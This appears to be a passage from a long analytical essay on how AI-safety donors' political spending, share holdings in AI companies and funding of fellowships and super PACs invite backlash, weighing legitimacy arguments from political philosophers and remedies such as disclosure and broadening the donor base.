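The dependence on share prices also affects organisations that investigate AI companies. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the break-in at Hugging Face. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. Stan (2026) warned in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of the companies being examined.

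Hedging also has a practical limit. Redwood could help in July because it already had experienced staff. A donor who sells AI shares only after a crisis has pushed up their price may be too late to build a team like that.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person replied that Claude, Anthropic's own model, gave an estimate of 10%, which the person thought was too low if anything. A fall of that size from $87.64 would cut the $144 billion in commitments to about $29 billion. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also heavily exposed to AI, so safety groups could lose several of their main funders at once.

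### Richest when the accusations are easiest to make

When AI shares rise, donors who hold them have more to spend but also look more self-interested. Opponents can easily question the motives of a donor who warns that AI is becoming dangerous while making billions from its progress, even if the donor plans to give all of it away. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) complained in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement had grown too close to AI companies.

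Critics can accuse a donor who holds Anthropic shares of wanting rules that protect the company from competitors or, conversely, of going easy on it because strict rules would lower the value of the shares. Roth Tran recognised a version of the second problem, that a foundation's staff may make less effort to fight a company if the endowment that pays them depends on its success. Moving the shares to a charity, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, does not remove this problem if the charity keeps them.

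Roth Tran suggested that foundations explain their strategy to the public or hold related assets that critics find less objectionable. Shares in chip makers might look better than shares in Anthropic, but Dickens's figures suggest that they would be a poor hedge. Explaining the strategy may not help much either, because opponents could effectively use even a reasonable summary of mission hedging, such as "We profit from AI so that we can restrain it", in attack advertisements.

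### A simple model of the decision

A donor deciding whether to spend visibly can compare the benefit with the extra harm the spending is likely to cause:

net value = benefit of spending − (chance of damaging exposure with spending − chance without it) × loss

Damaging exposure means news coverage or an opponent's campaign about the donor that harms the cause. Taking the chance of such exposure with the spending and subtracting the chance without it excludes attacks that would have happened anyway.

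The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that in calm times the spending brings 10 units of benefit but raises the chance of damaging exposure from 5% to 10%, and that exposure would do the cause 20 units of harm. The added 5 percentage points of risk amount to 1 unit of expected harm, so the net value is 9.

In a crisis, money might do more good because governments are ready to act, so suppose the benefit is 30. Attacks are also more likely whatever the donor does, and each does more damage. Suppose the chance of exposure is 40% without the spending and 50% with it, and the loss is 40. The spending then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing 40, which is an expected loss of 4, so its net value is 26. Spending is more worthwhile than in calm times, even though attacks are more likely and more damaging.

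| Situation | Benefit | Chance with spending | Chance without | Loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm times | 10 | 10% | 5% | 20 | 9 |
| Crisis | 30 | 50% | 40% | 40 | 26 |
| Crisis, larger loss because of AI shares | 30 | 50% | 40% | 70 | 23 |
| Crisis, no attacks without the spending | 30 | 50% | 0% | 40 | 10 |
| Crisis, no attacks without the spending and a larger loss | 30 | 50% | 0% | 70 | −5 |

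The result depends most on how likely attacks would be without the spending. Lowering that chance from 40% to zero reduces the net value from 26 to 10. If the loss from attacks rises from 40 to 70 because critics can point to the donor's AI shares, the net value falls by 3 points when that chance is 40% and by 15 when it is zero. With a loss of 70, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of attacks without it is above about 7%.

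The table treats the benefit as fixed, but AI shares should also give a donor more to spend. If attacks were likely anyway, the extra money would need to raise the benefit only from 30 to 33 to make up for the larger loss. If there would have been no attacks without the spending, the money would need to raise the benefit to 45. A famous donor who will face attacks regardless therefore has a much better case for holding AI shares.

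Even without political spending, the chance of attacks on Amodei and Moskovitz is clearly well above zero. Critics attacked Moskovitz's research grants and fellowships before Public First existed, and the White House memo about Amodei was mostly about his beliefs. A little-known researcher who gives $500,000 to a super PAC would have faced a chance close to zero without the gift, so most of the risk comes with the first visible gift, though an attack on someone voters have never heard of may do less damage.

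This reasoning can mislead donors who each use it alone. If one donor stops giving, the attacks will continue because critics can still write about the others, so each donor may conclude that the attacks are coming anyway and keep spending. If all the donors stopped, there might be far fewer attacks. Donors who decide together should therefore use a lower estimate of the chance of attacks without spending.

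The assumption that the benefit triples also matters. If the benefit stayed at 10 in a crisis, the net value would be 6 where attacks were likely anyway and −10 where they were not. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that the new money will arrive faster than anyone can use it, which would make each extra dollar less valuable. A high estimate of the benefit is more likely to be justified for a gift that lets an existing team work faster, or helps pass a bill already close to a vote, than for one to an organisation that still has to hire its staff.

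### What the model leaves out

The model includes harm to the cause as a single loss, but the donor bears only part of it. A university laboratory that took a research grant may lose credibility because its funder later paid for an election campaign. The laboratory had no say in that decision and may be reluctant to complain about a funder it depends on. A donor who counts only the damage to their own reputation will take more risk than the people they fund would choose.

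Some losses also last much longer than the crisis that caused them. Effective altruists were still dealing with the damage from the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange nearly four years later, in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026). That case is extreme because it involved fraud, but Zuckerberg's election grants were legal, and the bans they led to are still in force.

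If a loss of 40 recurred in each of three years, the total would be 120. The net value of spending in the crisis would fall from 26 to 18 if attacks were likely anyway, and from 10 to −30 if they were not. Benefits can last too, since a safety law that passes because of a campaign may stay in force long after people have forgotten who funded the campaign.

The formula also uses the same loss from an attack whether or not the donor spends, but a large gift can make an attack more damaging even if it would have happened anyway. Suppose the loss from an attack is 40 without the spending and 70 with it. The expected loss then rises from 16 (a 40% chance of losing 40) to 35 (a 50% chance of losing 70). Subtracting this increase of 19 from the spending's benefit reduces its net value from the original 26 to 11.

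This matters most for very large gifts, because each extra million tends to do less good than the last, as it probably did in the New York primary. A donor should stop giving when the next million is likely to do more harm than good.

Attacks can also help the donors by drawing attention to an issue on which most voters agree with them, a benefit the model doesn't include. danieleth expected heavy spending by both networks to draw attention to the issue too.

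Fast progress gives donors a reason to care less about lasting damage. A donor who expects governments and companies to make the most important decisions about AI by 2030 has little use for a good reputation in 2035. But if progress is slower than expected, safety groups will still need the trust of legislators who remember how their donors behaved.

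## Is large political giving by safety donors illegitimate in itself?

A donor can know how much damage public disapproval would do without knowing whether it would be justified. People sometimes resent influence that is justified. In the 1960s, several American foundations paid for drives to register Black voters in the South, and many white officials hated them for it. People also fail to object to influence that is wrong, often because they haven't heard about it.

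Several political philosophers have asked how much power over public decisions a democracy should allow a rich person, even one who means well and gets good results. They mostly write about foundations and schools, but their arguments also apply to AI safety donors.

### The case against large donors

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, calls private foundations plutocratic, meaning that they give people power because of their wealth. Voters can remove a senator and customers can leave a company, but nobody outside a foundation can dismiss its leaders. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, Reich also objects that taxpayers subsidise foundations and that foundations can preserve a donor's preferences forever. According to Stanford PACS, his 2018 book *Just Giving* argues that philanthropy currently fails democracy in many ways but could be redeemed.

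The complaint about subsidies applies to only some of safety donors' giving. Americans can deduct gifts to a foundation or research charity from their taxable income, but not gifts to a super PAC or a 501(c)(4).

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, argues in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) and the book *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that donors can have undemocratic influence even when they have good motives and help people. She described two harms in an interview with Wisehart (*Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022). Donors can take away citizens' equal say over things that affect them all, and they can expect the people they help to defer to their judgment.

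In one of her examples, the Gates Foundation offered grants to states applying for federal education money if they could show that they shared the foundation's priorities for school reform. The officials presumably wanted the money for their schools, so this was not corruption in the ordinary sense, but rich people's preferences still shaped education policy because they could afford to make the offer.

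*The Tyranny of Generosity* (Lechterman, 2021) argues that democracies need philanthropy, because donations let minorities pay for things the majority won't fund and keep advocacy groups independent of the government. In *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, Lechterman (2022) objects when donors take over decisions that citizens should make together, or turn unequal wealth into unequal political power. A hostile review that AIER reprinted replied that generosity cannot tyrannise, because tyrants, as Aristotle describes them, hoard wealth. That reply addresses the book's title, but Lechterman's complaint is about power and would apply however generous the donor was.

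Critics used to tell effective altruists that paying for mosquito nets treated the symptoms of poverty and that they should try to change political institutions instead. In *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, Lechterman (2020) warned these critics that if effective altruists took this advice, a movement with many wealthy supporters could drown out opponents who had less money to publicise their views.

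Lechterman borrows the philosopher Daniel Viehoff's idea that treating people fairly in a debate means setting aside arbitrary advantages over them. Someone with a loud voice should not shout down opponents at a town meeting, because loudness doesn't make an opinion more credible. Lechterman thinks money can work the same way. Donors who use greater wealth to win a political argument treat their opponents as obstacles to overcome, when they ought to reason with them as equals.

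The philosopher Crary (2024) continues the older criticism, arguing that effective altruists neglect movements for social justice and so overlook the political roots of misery. *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (Freiman 2025) defends the movement against the charge of ignoring institutions, but that defence does little to help a donor whom critics accuse of having too much influence over institutions.

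### Speaking for people who have no lobby

Defenders of large donors reply that democracies already neglect some people. Future generations cannot vote or hire lobbyists, and large groups of living people do not always defend their interests. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. An AI company that would lose $50 million from a new rule has good reason to fight it, but a citizen whom the rule would make slightly safer has little reason even to write a letter. A donor can pay for the lobby that those citizens are unlikely to create.

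*Defending philanthropy against democracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that critics tend to confuse democracy with the American government. In its example, a donor lets Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates and Warren Buffett vote on how to spend the money. Everyone would call that undemocratic because the three men represent so few people. But American voters also represent only some of the people whom American decisions affect, and an accident with a powerful AI system could hurt people in any country.

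This is a good reason to doubt that Congress represents everyone with a stake in AI. But nobody chose Moskovitz, Tallinn and Amodei to speak for foreigners or the unborn, and they are no more representative than Bezos, Gates and Buffett. Other donors, including those who want AI to develop faster so that it cures diseases sooner, can also claim to speak for future people. And a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who can vote now, so current voters have reason to care about the risk too.

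A policy fellow in a senator's office can draw attention to risks that no company has an interest in discussing, so the argument partly supports fellowships. It would also support advertisements that explained those risks to voters, but many of the super PACs' advertisements never mention AI. An advertisement about healthcare might help elect someone who cares about future generations, but it doesn't prompt voters to consider them.

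Such an advertisement also comes close to paternalism as Saunders-Hastings defines it. According to Boesch (2024), her definition in *Private virtues, public vices* covers attempts to influence or circumvent people's choices that express a low opinion of their ability to choose well for themselves. A donor who thinks AI might kill everyone, but pays for advertisements about inflation because voters respond to them better, is bypassing their judgment on the more important subject. Campaigns of every kind do this, but it makes it harder for safety donors to say that they are giving neglected people a voice.

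### Taking risks that governments avoid

Reich partly defends foundations in a 2013 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). He argues that they can fund a wider variety of public goods than a government would, which he calls pluralism. They can also run risky, long-term experiments that neither companies nor elected officials would attempt, which he calls discovery. They can take these risks because of the same lack of accountability that makes them suspect.

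Reich came to doubt the pluralism argument, because ordinary people's donations can provide variety too. Boston Review's *Co-opting Nonprofits*, a response to the essay, pointed out that the people who run foundations are often campaign donors themselves or close to them. Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, have also given millions to help elect Democrats. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, Saunders-Hastings questioned whether governments neglect the views of the rich. She suggested taxing philanthropists and distributing the proceeds as large grants that anyone could compete for, with a jury or lottery choosing the winners.

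Reich thought discovery was a better justification, because politicians often interfere with public grants. For example, the Senate had just voted to stop funding nearly all political science research through the National Science Foundation. CSIP's *Just Giving*, a review of the later book, explains that Reich wants foundations to do what states and markets are unlikely to do, such as promote justice between generations.

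Research on how to control AI systems fits this description well. Safety donors paid for it when few governments were interested, and if it fails, nobody has to live under a bad law. Policy advocacy can fit too, but only on the condition Reich set in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, that citizens and public officials eventually come to approve of the new policies foundations develop.

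By that standard, privately paid staff in Congress are justifiable as a trial. They show legislators what more technical help would let them do, and Congress can then decide whether to pay for it. But Congress stopped funding its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. A donor who supplies substitutes for decades is no longer running a trial and might be overriding that choice. Lechterman similarly thinks private help with a public responsibility should be temporary and prepare the government to take over.

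The discovery argument provides almost no justification for election advertising. A super PAC's purpose is to decide who has power. It may learn which messages work, but it doesn't show the public a new way of governing AI that they can examine and adopt.

Reich did not want reputation to keep foundations accountable, because a foundation that fears criticism will avoid risks. Safety donors who gave up every project that might embarrass them would therefore lose much of this defence of their influence.

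### Elected officials still decide

The writer Scott Alexander argues that people worry too much about billionaires' giving because it is tiny next to government budgets. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism* reports that the top 50 donors gave $16 billion in 2024, while the federal budget was almost $7 trillion, over 400 times as much. This comparison should reassure people who fear that donors will replace the state, but it is a poor measure of political influence, because a fellow whose salary is trivial by federal standards may help write a rule for an entire industry. In New York, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than three times what Alex Bores's own campaign had raised by early June.

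Defenders can say that officials and voters make the final decisions no matter how much donors spend. A senator can ignore a fellow's advice or dismiss the fellow. Voters in Oregon and New York rejected the two candidates on whom donors linked to AI safety had spent more than $10 million each.

The senator's consent makes fellowships different from the Gates Foundation's offer. According to its director, Horizon did not require senators to support any particular policy, whereas the states had to show that they agreed with Gates. But the donor still chose the subject. A busy office with a free specialist in AI catastrophes and nobody who knows about biased algorithms will probably do more about catastrophes, so the donor has influenced which decisions reach the senator, even though the senator still makes them.

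Saunders-Hastings, in an exchange about *The Tyranny of Generosity*, warned against treating approval by elected officials as enough to settle the matter. Large gifts with conditions can rule out options before the people affected have had a chance to discuss them, and those people may object even when officials do not. So critics such as Deborah Raji, who wanted Congress to spend more time on present harms, deserve an answer on the merits even though the senators were happy with their fellows. This doesn't mean that fellowships are illegitimate.

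The appeal to elected officials is partly circular for election advertising, because the advertising helps decide who those officials are, though voters can still say no, and did. Super PACs also spend to show sitting legislators how they treat allies and opponents. If a legislator drops a bill because of what a super PAC did to someone else, voters have had no say in that decision. Such spending is much closer to the Gates Foundation's offer than a fellowship is, because it rewards officials who adopt the donor's position and may punish those who don't.

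### Does industry money justify matching it?

Safety donors can point out that AI companies and their investors already spend heavily. Boesch notes that Saunders-Hastings accepts that undemocratic giving is sometimes justified as a "countervailing force" to more powerful undemocratic influences. Lechterman makes a similar exception and compares it to the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that foreign states should normally stay out of civil wars, but that one may intervene to counteract another that has already done so. Lechterman's examples are campaigns against tobacco marketing and against energy companies' efforts to distort views of climate change.

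The comparison justifies less than donors might like, because on Walzer's account a state that counters a foreign intervention should restore the balance between the local sides, not win the war for one of them. Super PACs favouring regulation outspent the industry's in New York and, by Gage's count, across all the 2026 elections. Safety donors could reply that companies also spend tens of millions on lobbying, but then each side can claim to be behind by choosing which money to count.

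Matching an industry's spending also restores a balance between rich people, but it may leave ordinary citizens with a smaller share of the debate. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on an issue and small donors who oppose it spend $1 million. The small donors pay for just under 5% of what the public hears. If a billionaire then spends $19 million against the industry, the two sides become equal, but the small donors' share falls to 2.5%.

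This is an improvement only if the billionaire says what the small donors would have said. Safety donors have some grounds for thinking they speak for them, since most Americans want stricter safety rules. But the public did not choose which law to promote or which candidate to attack, and it worries more about people misusing AI than about the runaway AI that many donors emphasise.

Still, without new rules, a few executives would make most of these decisions, rather than citizens together. A campaign for a law that lets public officials inspect dangerous AI systems therefore uses private power to bring a private decision under public control. That is easier to defend than using private power to keep control private. This argument is less convincing for a donor who also owns part of an AI company, and it depends on officials being free to disagree with the donor once the law passes.

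### Does believing in a catastrophe change what a donor may do?

Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may think it absurd to worry about equal influence. *High stakes instrumentalism and billionaire philanthropy*, another forum post, discusses the view that when a mistake could be disastrous, getting the right result matters more than who decides. This view has some force in an emergency. Lechterman accepts that people sometimes accept less respect in exchange for a better chance of survival.

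In an ordinary rescue, though, the person in danger can usually see the danger. A safety donor decides for everyone else, including experts who disagree, that there is an emergency. A comment on the forum post also points out that high stakes don't justify billionaires' influence if a more democratic policy would prevent the same errors. For instance, a law could reserve a fund for global health and let the public decide how to spend it within that field. Governments could do the same for AI safety research.

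A sincere belief that lives are at stake cannot be enough to justify unlimited political spending, because it would justify unlimited spending by sincere opponents too. Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's largest donors, wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would lead to deaths and that letting people die for lack of it was a form of murder. The industry's network could also say that it was only countering safety donors' money, since those donors were paying for fellowships and think tanks years before Leading the Future existed.

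Safety donors may have better evidence than Andreessen, and that would be a good reason for them to give more. But the two sides disagree about whose evidence is better, so the rule for how much influence each may have cannot depend on it. Reich similarly suspected that some critics of foundations would have celebrated the same tactics if they had been used to support policies those critics liked.

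Donors can test a plan by imagining how they would react if an equally wealthy opponent did the same thing. Few safety advocates would mind if Andreessen funded research on AI's benefits and published the results. Many would be alarmed if Andreessen paid the salaries of the Senate staff who work on AI rules, even through an institute that promised to be neutral. They would at least want to know about it and to see other funders involved. Safety advocates did object when Leading the Future attacked Bores on immigration, because its reason for opposing him was a law on AI. An advertisement that names its backers and argues about AI passes this test more easily, although the side with more money can still drown out the other.

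## Can donors lower the cost by disclosing, diversifying or staying out?

Donors who name themselves make their political spending easier to justify, but critics may attack them just as often as anonymous donors. Donors also try to reduce suspicion in other ways, such as restricting how a gift can be used, recruiting ordinary supporters, leaving sensitive fields and avoiding elections. These steps may not reduce attacks either. All of them have drawbacks, and there is little evidence that most of them work.

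### Naming the donors

In April 2026 Transformer argued that Public First should disclose its donors, because at least $5.5 million of its super PACs' money came from unnamed sources. Federal filings named only the six people who had given to the super PACs directly.

The hidden sum has more than quadrupled since then. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Public First Action had sent the three super PACs $24.3 million. The three had raised about $29.7 million by the end of September, not counting transfers among themselves, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Roughly four fifths of their money therefore came from donors voters cannot identify.

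Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, which makes its secrecy about donors awkward. Transformer accepted that disclosure by AI companies and disclosure by donors have different purposes, since the first helps the public judge whether a model is dangerous and the second helps voters judge who is trying to influence them. But Public First also accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, which is less convincing from a group that hides its donors.

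Public First declined to discuss them. Michael Cohen, its largest named individual donor at the time, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, although Transformer knew of no other AI group that was then moving money from a non-profit into super PACs. Leading the Future was not fully open either. The AI company Perplexity, a government contractor, gave it $100,000 through a separate entity. In May a watchdog accused two of its super PACs of hiding which companies they paid, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

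A better argument for anonymity is that named donors become targets. In 1958 the US Supreme Court let the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, withhold the names of its Alabama members from the state because members had lost jobs and received threats after being named. Safety donors can point to the Treasury's reported plans for George Soros's foundations. But someone who gives a large sum to sway an election has a weaker claim to privacy than someone who joins a civil rights group. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that led to super PACs, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for election spending.

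Opponents use disclosed names to criticize donors. Transformer publishes a list of its funders. When it asked Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's non-profit arm, to comment on a story, he replied that those funders were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI" (Transformer, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*). Critics on the left also search donation records. In *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, Shultz (2026) searched state as well as federal databases and presented Brown's gifts to Republicans as part of Anthropic's effort to please the Trump administration.

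When donors are secret, however, people guess who they are. When Public First launched in November 2025, Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck* repeated a New York Times report that Dustin Moskovitz, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Anthropic's Jack Clark seemed to be involved. A representative told Gizmodo that neither Moskovitz nor his philanthropic organisations were funding the effort. Without a list of donors, readers could not check, and Moskovitz risked being blamed for the group despite the denial.

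Anthropic may also have received more attention than its share of the funding warranted. According to figures in Axios, it had supplied only about a quarter of the money Public First Action had raised by the end of June. Reporters called the group "Anthropic-backed" partly because Anthropic was the only backer they could name.

The experiments on political advertisements suggest that naming rich donors does a campaign little harm, while a news story about hidden donors can hurt it more. Similarly, in 1993 research on mock trials, a damaging fact hurt one side less when its own lawyer revealed it first. None of this research was about AI, but early disclosure still has better evidence behind it than any other remedy. Donors who are already hated, as Elon Musk was by many Wisconsin voters, are a likely exception.

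### Anthropic's restriction and Amodei's gift

Donors can also attach conditions to a gift so that critics cannot accuse them of buying elections. Anthropic did this but did not mention the restriction in its February announcement. In that post, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the money would support public education about AI and complained about the "vast resources" going to opposing political groups.

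That day, Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) described the recipient as a super PAC, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift in its headline as money for candidates. The journalists can hardly be blamed for missing a condition that neither the donor nor the recipient had announced.

The misunderstanding helped Public First. Transformer suggested that Anthropic's supposed backing made the network look like a serious rival to Leading the Future, attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted to support regulation. Announcing the restriction in February would have reduced these benefits. Federal contractors cannot contribute to federal elections, so Anthropic may have had no choice about the restriction, but it could have disclosed it.

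The restriction became public in April, so later coverage shows whether people took it into account. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) described it correctly on 9 July, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) did so two weeks later. Others ignored it. In June Fortune (2026) wrote that two AI companies had spent $27 million on the Manhattan primary, and Micah Lasher rebuked both companies in his victory speech. In September Campaign Legal Center included Anthropic among donors making "an open effort to elect candidates". In November Koltai described both networks' super PACs as funded by the industry's heavyweights.

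Reporters who covered the gift usually described the restriction accurately, but people writing about the wider fight over AI money usually left it out. That omission is partly defensible, because Anthropic's gifts free up other donors' money for elections. The restriction probably protected Anthropic from legal trouble much better than it protected its reputation.

Dario Amodei's personal gift was simpler. He gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it on campaigns, and the PAC's filing named him. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) correctly reported the amount, recipient and permitted use the next day. The newspaper has published several investigations into the safety movement's funding, but the filing had already disclosed this gift.

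Even so, disclosure did not prevent every error. The same article said the super PAC had received $5,000 from OpenAI, but according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, the donor was Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee. Disclosure also did not stop Amodei's opponents from attacking his Democratic ties in September.

The filing also came too late for the voters most affected, those in Manhattan. Amodei gave on 4 May, and four Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, according to Citation Needed. On 12 June the super PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily on Alex Bores. The filing that named these donors came out on 15 July, after the 23 June primary. The donors obeyed the law, but they could have told voters who was paying before the primary, at no expense, by announcing their gifts when they made them.

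### Broadening the base

A cause with many kinds of supporters is harder to dismiss as one billionaire's project. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). It hoped to raise $15 million and had raised most of that by October. Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, according to Gage.

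All five candidates it opposed in the general election lost. Gage warned against reading much into this, because most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The complaints about Guardrails are more informative. Some Democrats told Curi that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI. They objected to the group's strategy, not to its funders, which is the result a donor would hope for from broadening the donor base. This is only one case, though, and the group is less than six months old.

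Guardrails is also more of a coalition than a mass movement. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, founded it, and union members joined their unions for reasons other than AI. But those members can vote out union leaders who spend their dues badly, and nobody has that power over Moskovitz or Amodei.

Public First's supporters are less varied than its organisers imply. Brad Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. That makes it harder to call the network a front for Anthropic, but it will not impress a voter who distrusts the whole industry. Small donors from outside the industry would do more to reassure that voter, although in one experiment an advertisement from a group with small donors was no more persuasive than one from a group with large donors.

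Whether donors can pay for a real membership is less clear. A 1986 study by the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that foundation grants to the civil rights movement mostly arrived after protests had begun, and went largely to moderate and professional organisations. Moms Demand Action likewise had volunteers before it had Michael Bloomberg's money. Among AI safety groups, Encode comes closest to this pattern. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while still at school, to oppose a California ballot measure on the use of algorithms in bail decisions.

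Money can help a membership grow once it exists. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared strong and weak local chapters of two national organisations. The strong chapters signed people up for one-off actions, but they also trained members and gave them real responsibility. A donor could pay for that training, though it would be slower than buying advertisements. A good test of success would be whether the chapters kept meeting after the grant ended.

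Donors who succeed in diversifying will lose some control. The Future of Life Institute has offered grants to religious groups for work on AI, and parents already support Guardrails, but both groups may care more about children's use of chatbots than about AI systems escaping human control. Donors who fund a parents' group and then insist that it campaign about extinction are astroturfing again.

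Safety donors have also tried to recruit from both parties. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Republican support could protect safety groups from hostile officials, and the next AI law may need it. But the network's advertisements seemed to praise or criticise Trump depending on which voters they targeted. Koltai found this in Texas, where the network backed both the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. Side by side, the advertisements look cynical. Leading the Future did the same, so it was poorly placed to criticise the network for it.

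### Keeping a distance

Some donors have tried to reduce attacks by leaving controversial fields. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several of them, including wild animal and invertebrate welfare and the possible moral status of AI systems. Moskovitz wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that such grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, besides using money. He did not want to justify each decision in detail, because he thought more information would give critics more to attack.

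Moskovitz's explanation is plausible, but the withdrawals do not seem to have protected the wider movement. Two years later, the memo that a Trump adviser sent around the White House still mocked effective altruists for caring about shrimp and digital minds. Other people in the movement still supported those causes, so critics could keep bringing them up. Moskovitz may have had fewer arguments to handle himself, which was part of his aim, but groups in those fields lost a major funder.

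A new name has not created much distance either. Within a year of Open Philanthropy becoming Coefficient Giving, Curi was describing it as a philanthropy with close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic. If a funder did change its name to escape criticism, reporters would probably notice and treat the change as evidence that it had something to hide.

Organisations that receive grants can refuse money from AI companies. METR, for example, does not accept payment from the companies whose models it evaluates. Refusing the money removes an obvious reason to go easy on these companies, so a group that judges them has good reason to refuse it whether or not that prevents attacks.

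It is unlikely to silence critics, however. Crozier's complaint in the Washington Examiner about "independent" groups was about Anthropic's allies as well as Anthropic itself. To answer it fully, a group would also have to refuse donors who own shares in the company, which would rule out Moskovitz, Tallinn and many of the people likely to give most over the next few years.

Donors can also support groups before a crisis, so that nobody can accuse them of inventing the groups to exploit it. Encode has a good answer to that charge because of its history, but OpenAI still demanded to know who funded it. Critics of the response to the Hugging Face break-in even cited the groups' readiness as evidence of a plot. The best reason to build groups early is that they can do useful work when a crisis comes.

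### Staying out of elections

The strongest argument for staying out is that large majorities already want stricter AI rules, so safety donors have little persuading to do, and their money gives opponents something to talk about besides the rules. According to Transformer, Carson himself has said that Public First needs less money than Leading the Future because the public is on its side.

The industry's record in 2026 strengthens the case for staying out. Gage reported that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, and its early attacks seem to have helped Bores. If industry money repels voters, safety donors could sit out elections and let their opponents waste their money. That would also protect the researchers and policy fellows the donors fund, who depend on looking neutral.

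But staying out of elections would not have prevented the earlier attacks. Politico published its investigation of the fellowships two years before Public First existed, and David Sacks made his accusation of regulatory capture a month before Public First launched. To avoid those attacks, donors would have had to give up most of their policy work as well.

Staying out would also leave legislators without support when they most need it. Leading the Future told CNBC that it supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor had weakened. It still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. Other legislators could reasonably conclude that proposing a weak bill from the start is safer, and few voters would hear about the stronger one.

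danieleth predicted in 2025 that without a counterweight the AI industry would become about as dominant in politics as the cryptocurrency industry. Leading the Future's poor results in November suggest that this was too pessimistic. Those results came after a year of opposition from Public First, though, and voters' anger about data centres may not last until 2028.

As a compromise, donors could spend only to defend legislators whom the industry attacks over AI. In New York, for example, they could have paid only for advertisements answering the attacks on Bores. This approach would let the industry decide which races donors enter, and donors would miss chances to help good candidates whom nobody had attacked. Neither network has tried it, so its effect on backlash is unknown.

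### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces the damage | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming donors early | Moderate, from experiments on other subjects | Privacy, and some safety from hostile officials |
| Restricting a gift | Weak; many critics ignored Anthropic's restriction | Use of the money in elections |
| Broadening the base | Some, from gun control and Guardrails | Time, and control over the cause's aims |
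| Working with both parties | Little so far | A consistent message |
| Leaving sensitive fields or renaming | Almost none; attacks continued | Good projects in the abandoned fields |
| Refusing industry money | Untested | A large share of likely donations |
| Staying out of elections | Untested; attacks began before the super PACs | The ability to defend legislators |

Disclosure can make it harder to diversify. If Public First named every donor, it might lose those who work at AI companies whose bosses oppose regulation. It could instead name only people who give more than, say, $100,000. A junior engineer at OpenAI could then give the non-profit $500 without the company's president finding out, and voters would probably still learn who had supplied most of the $24.3 million.
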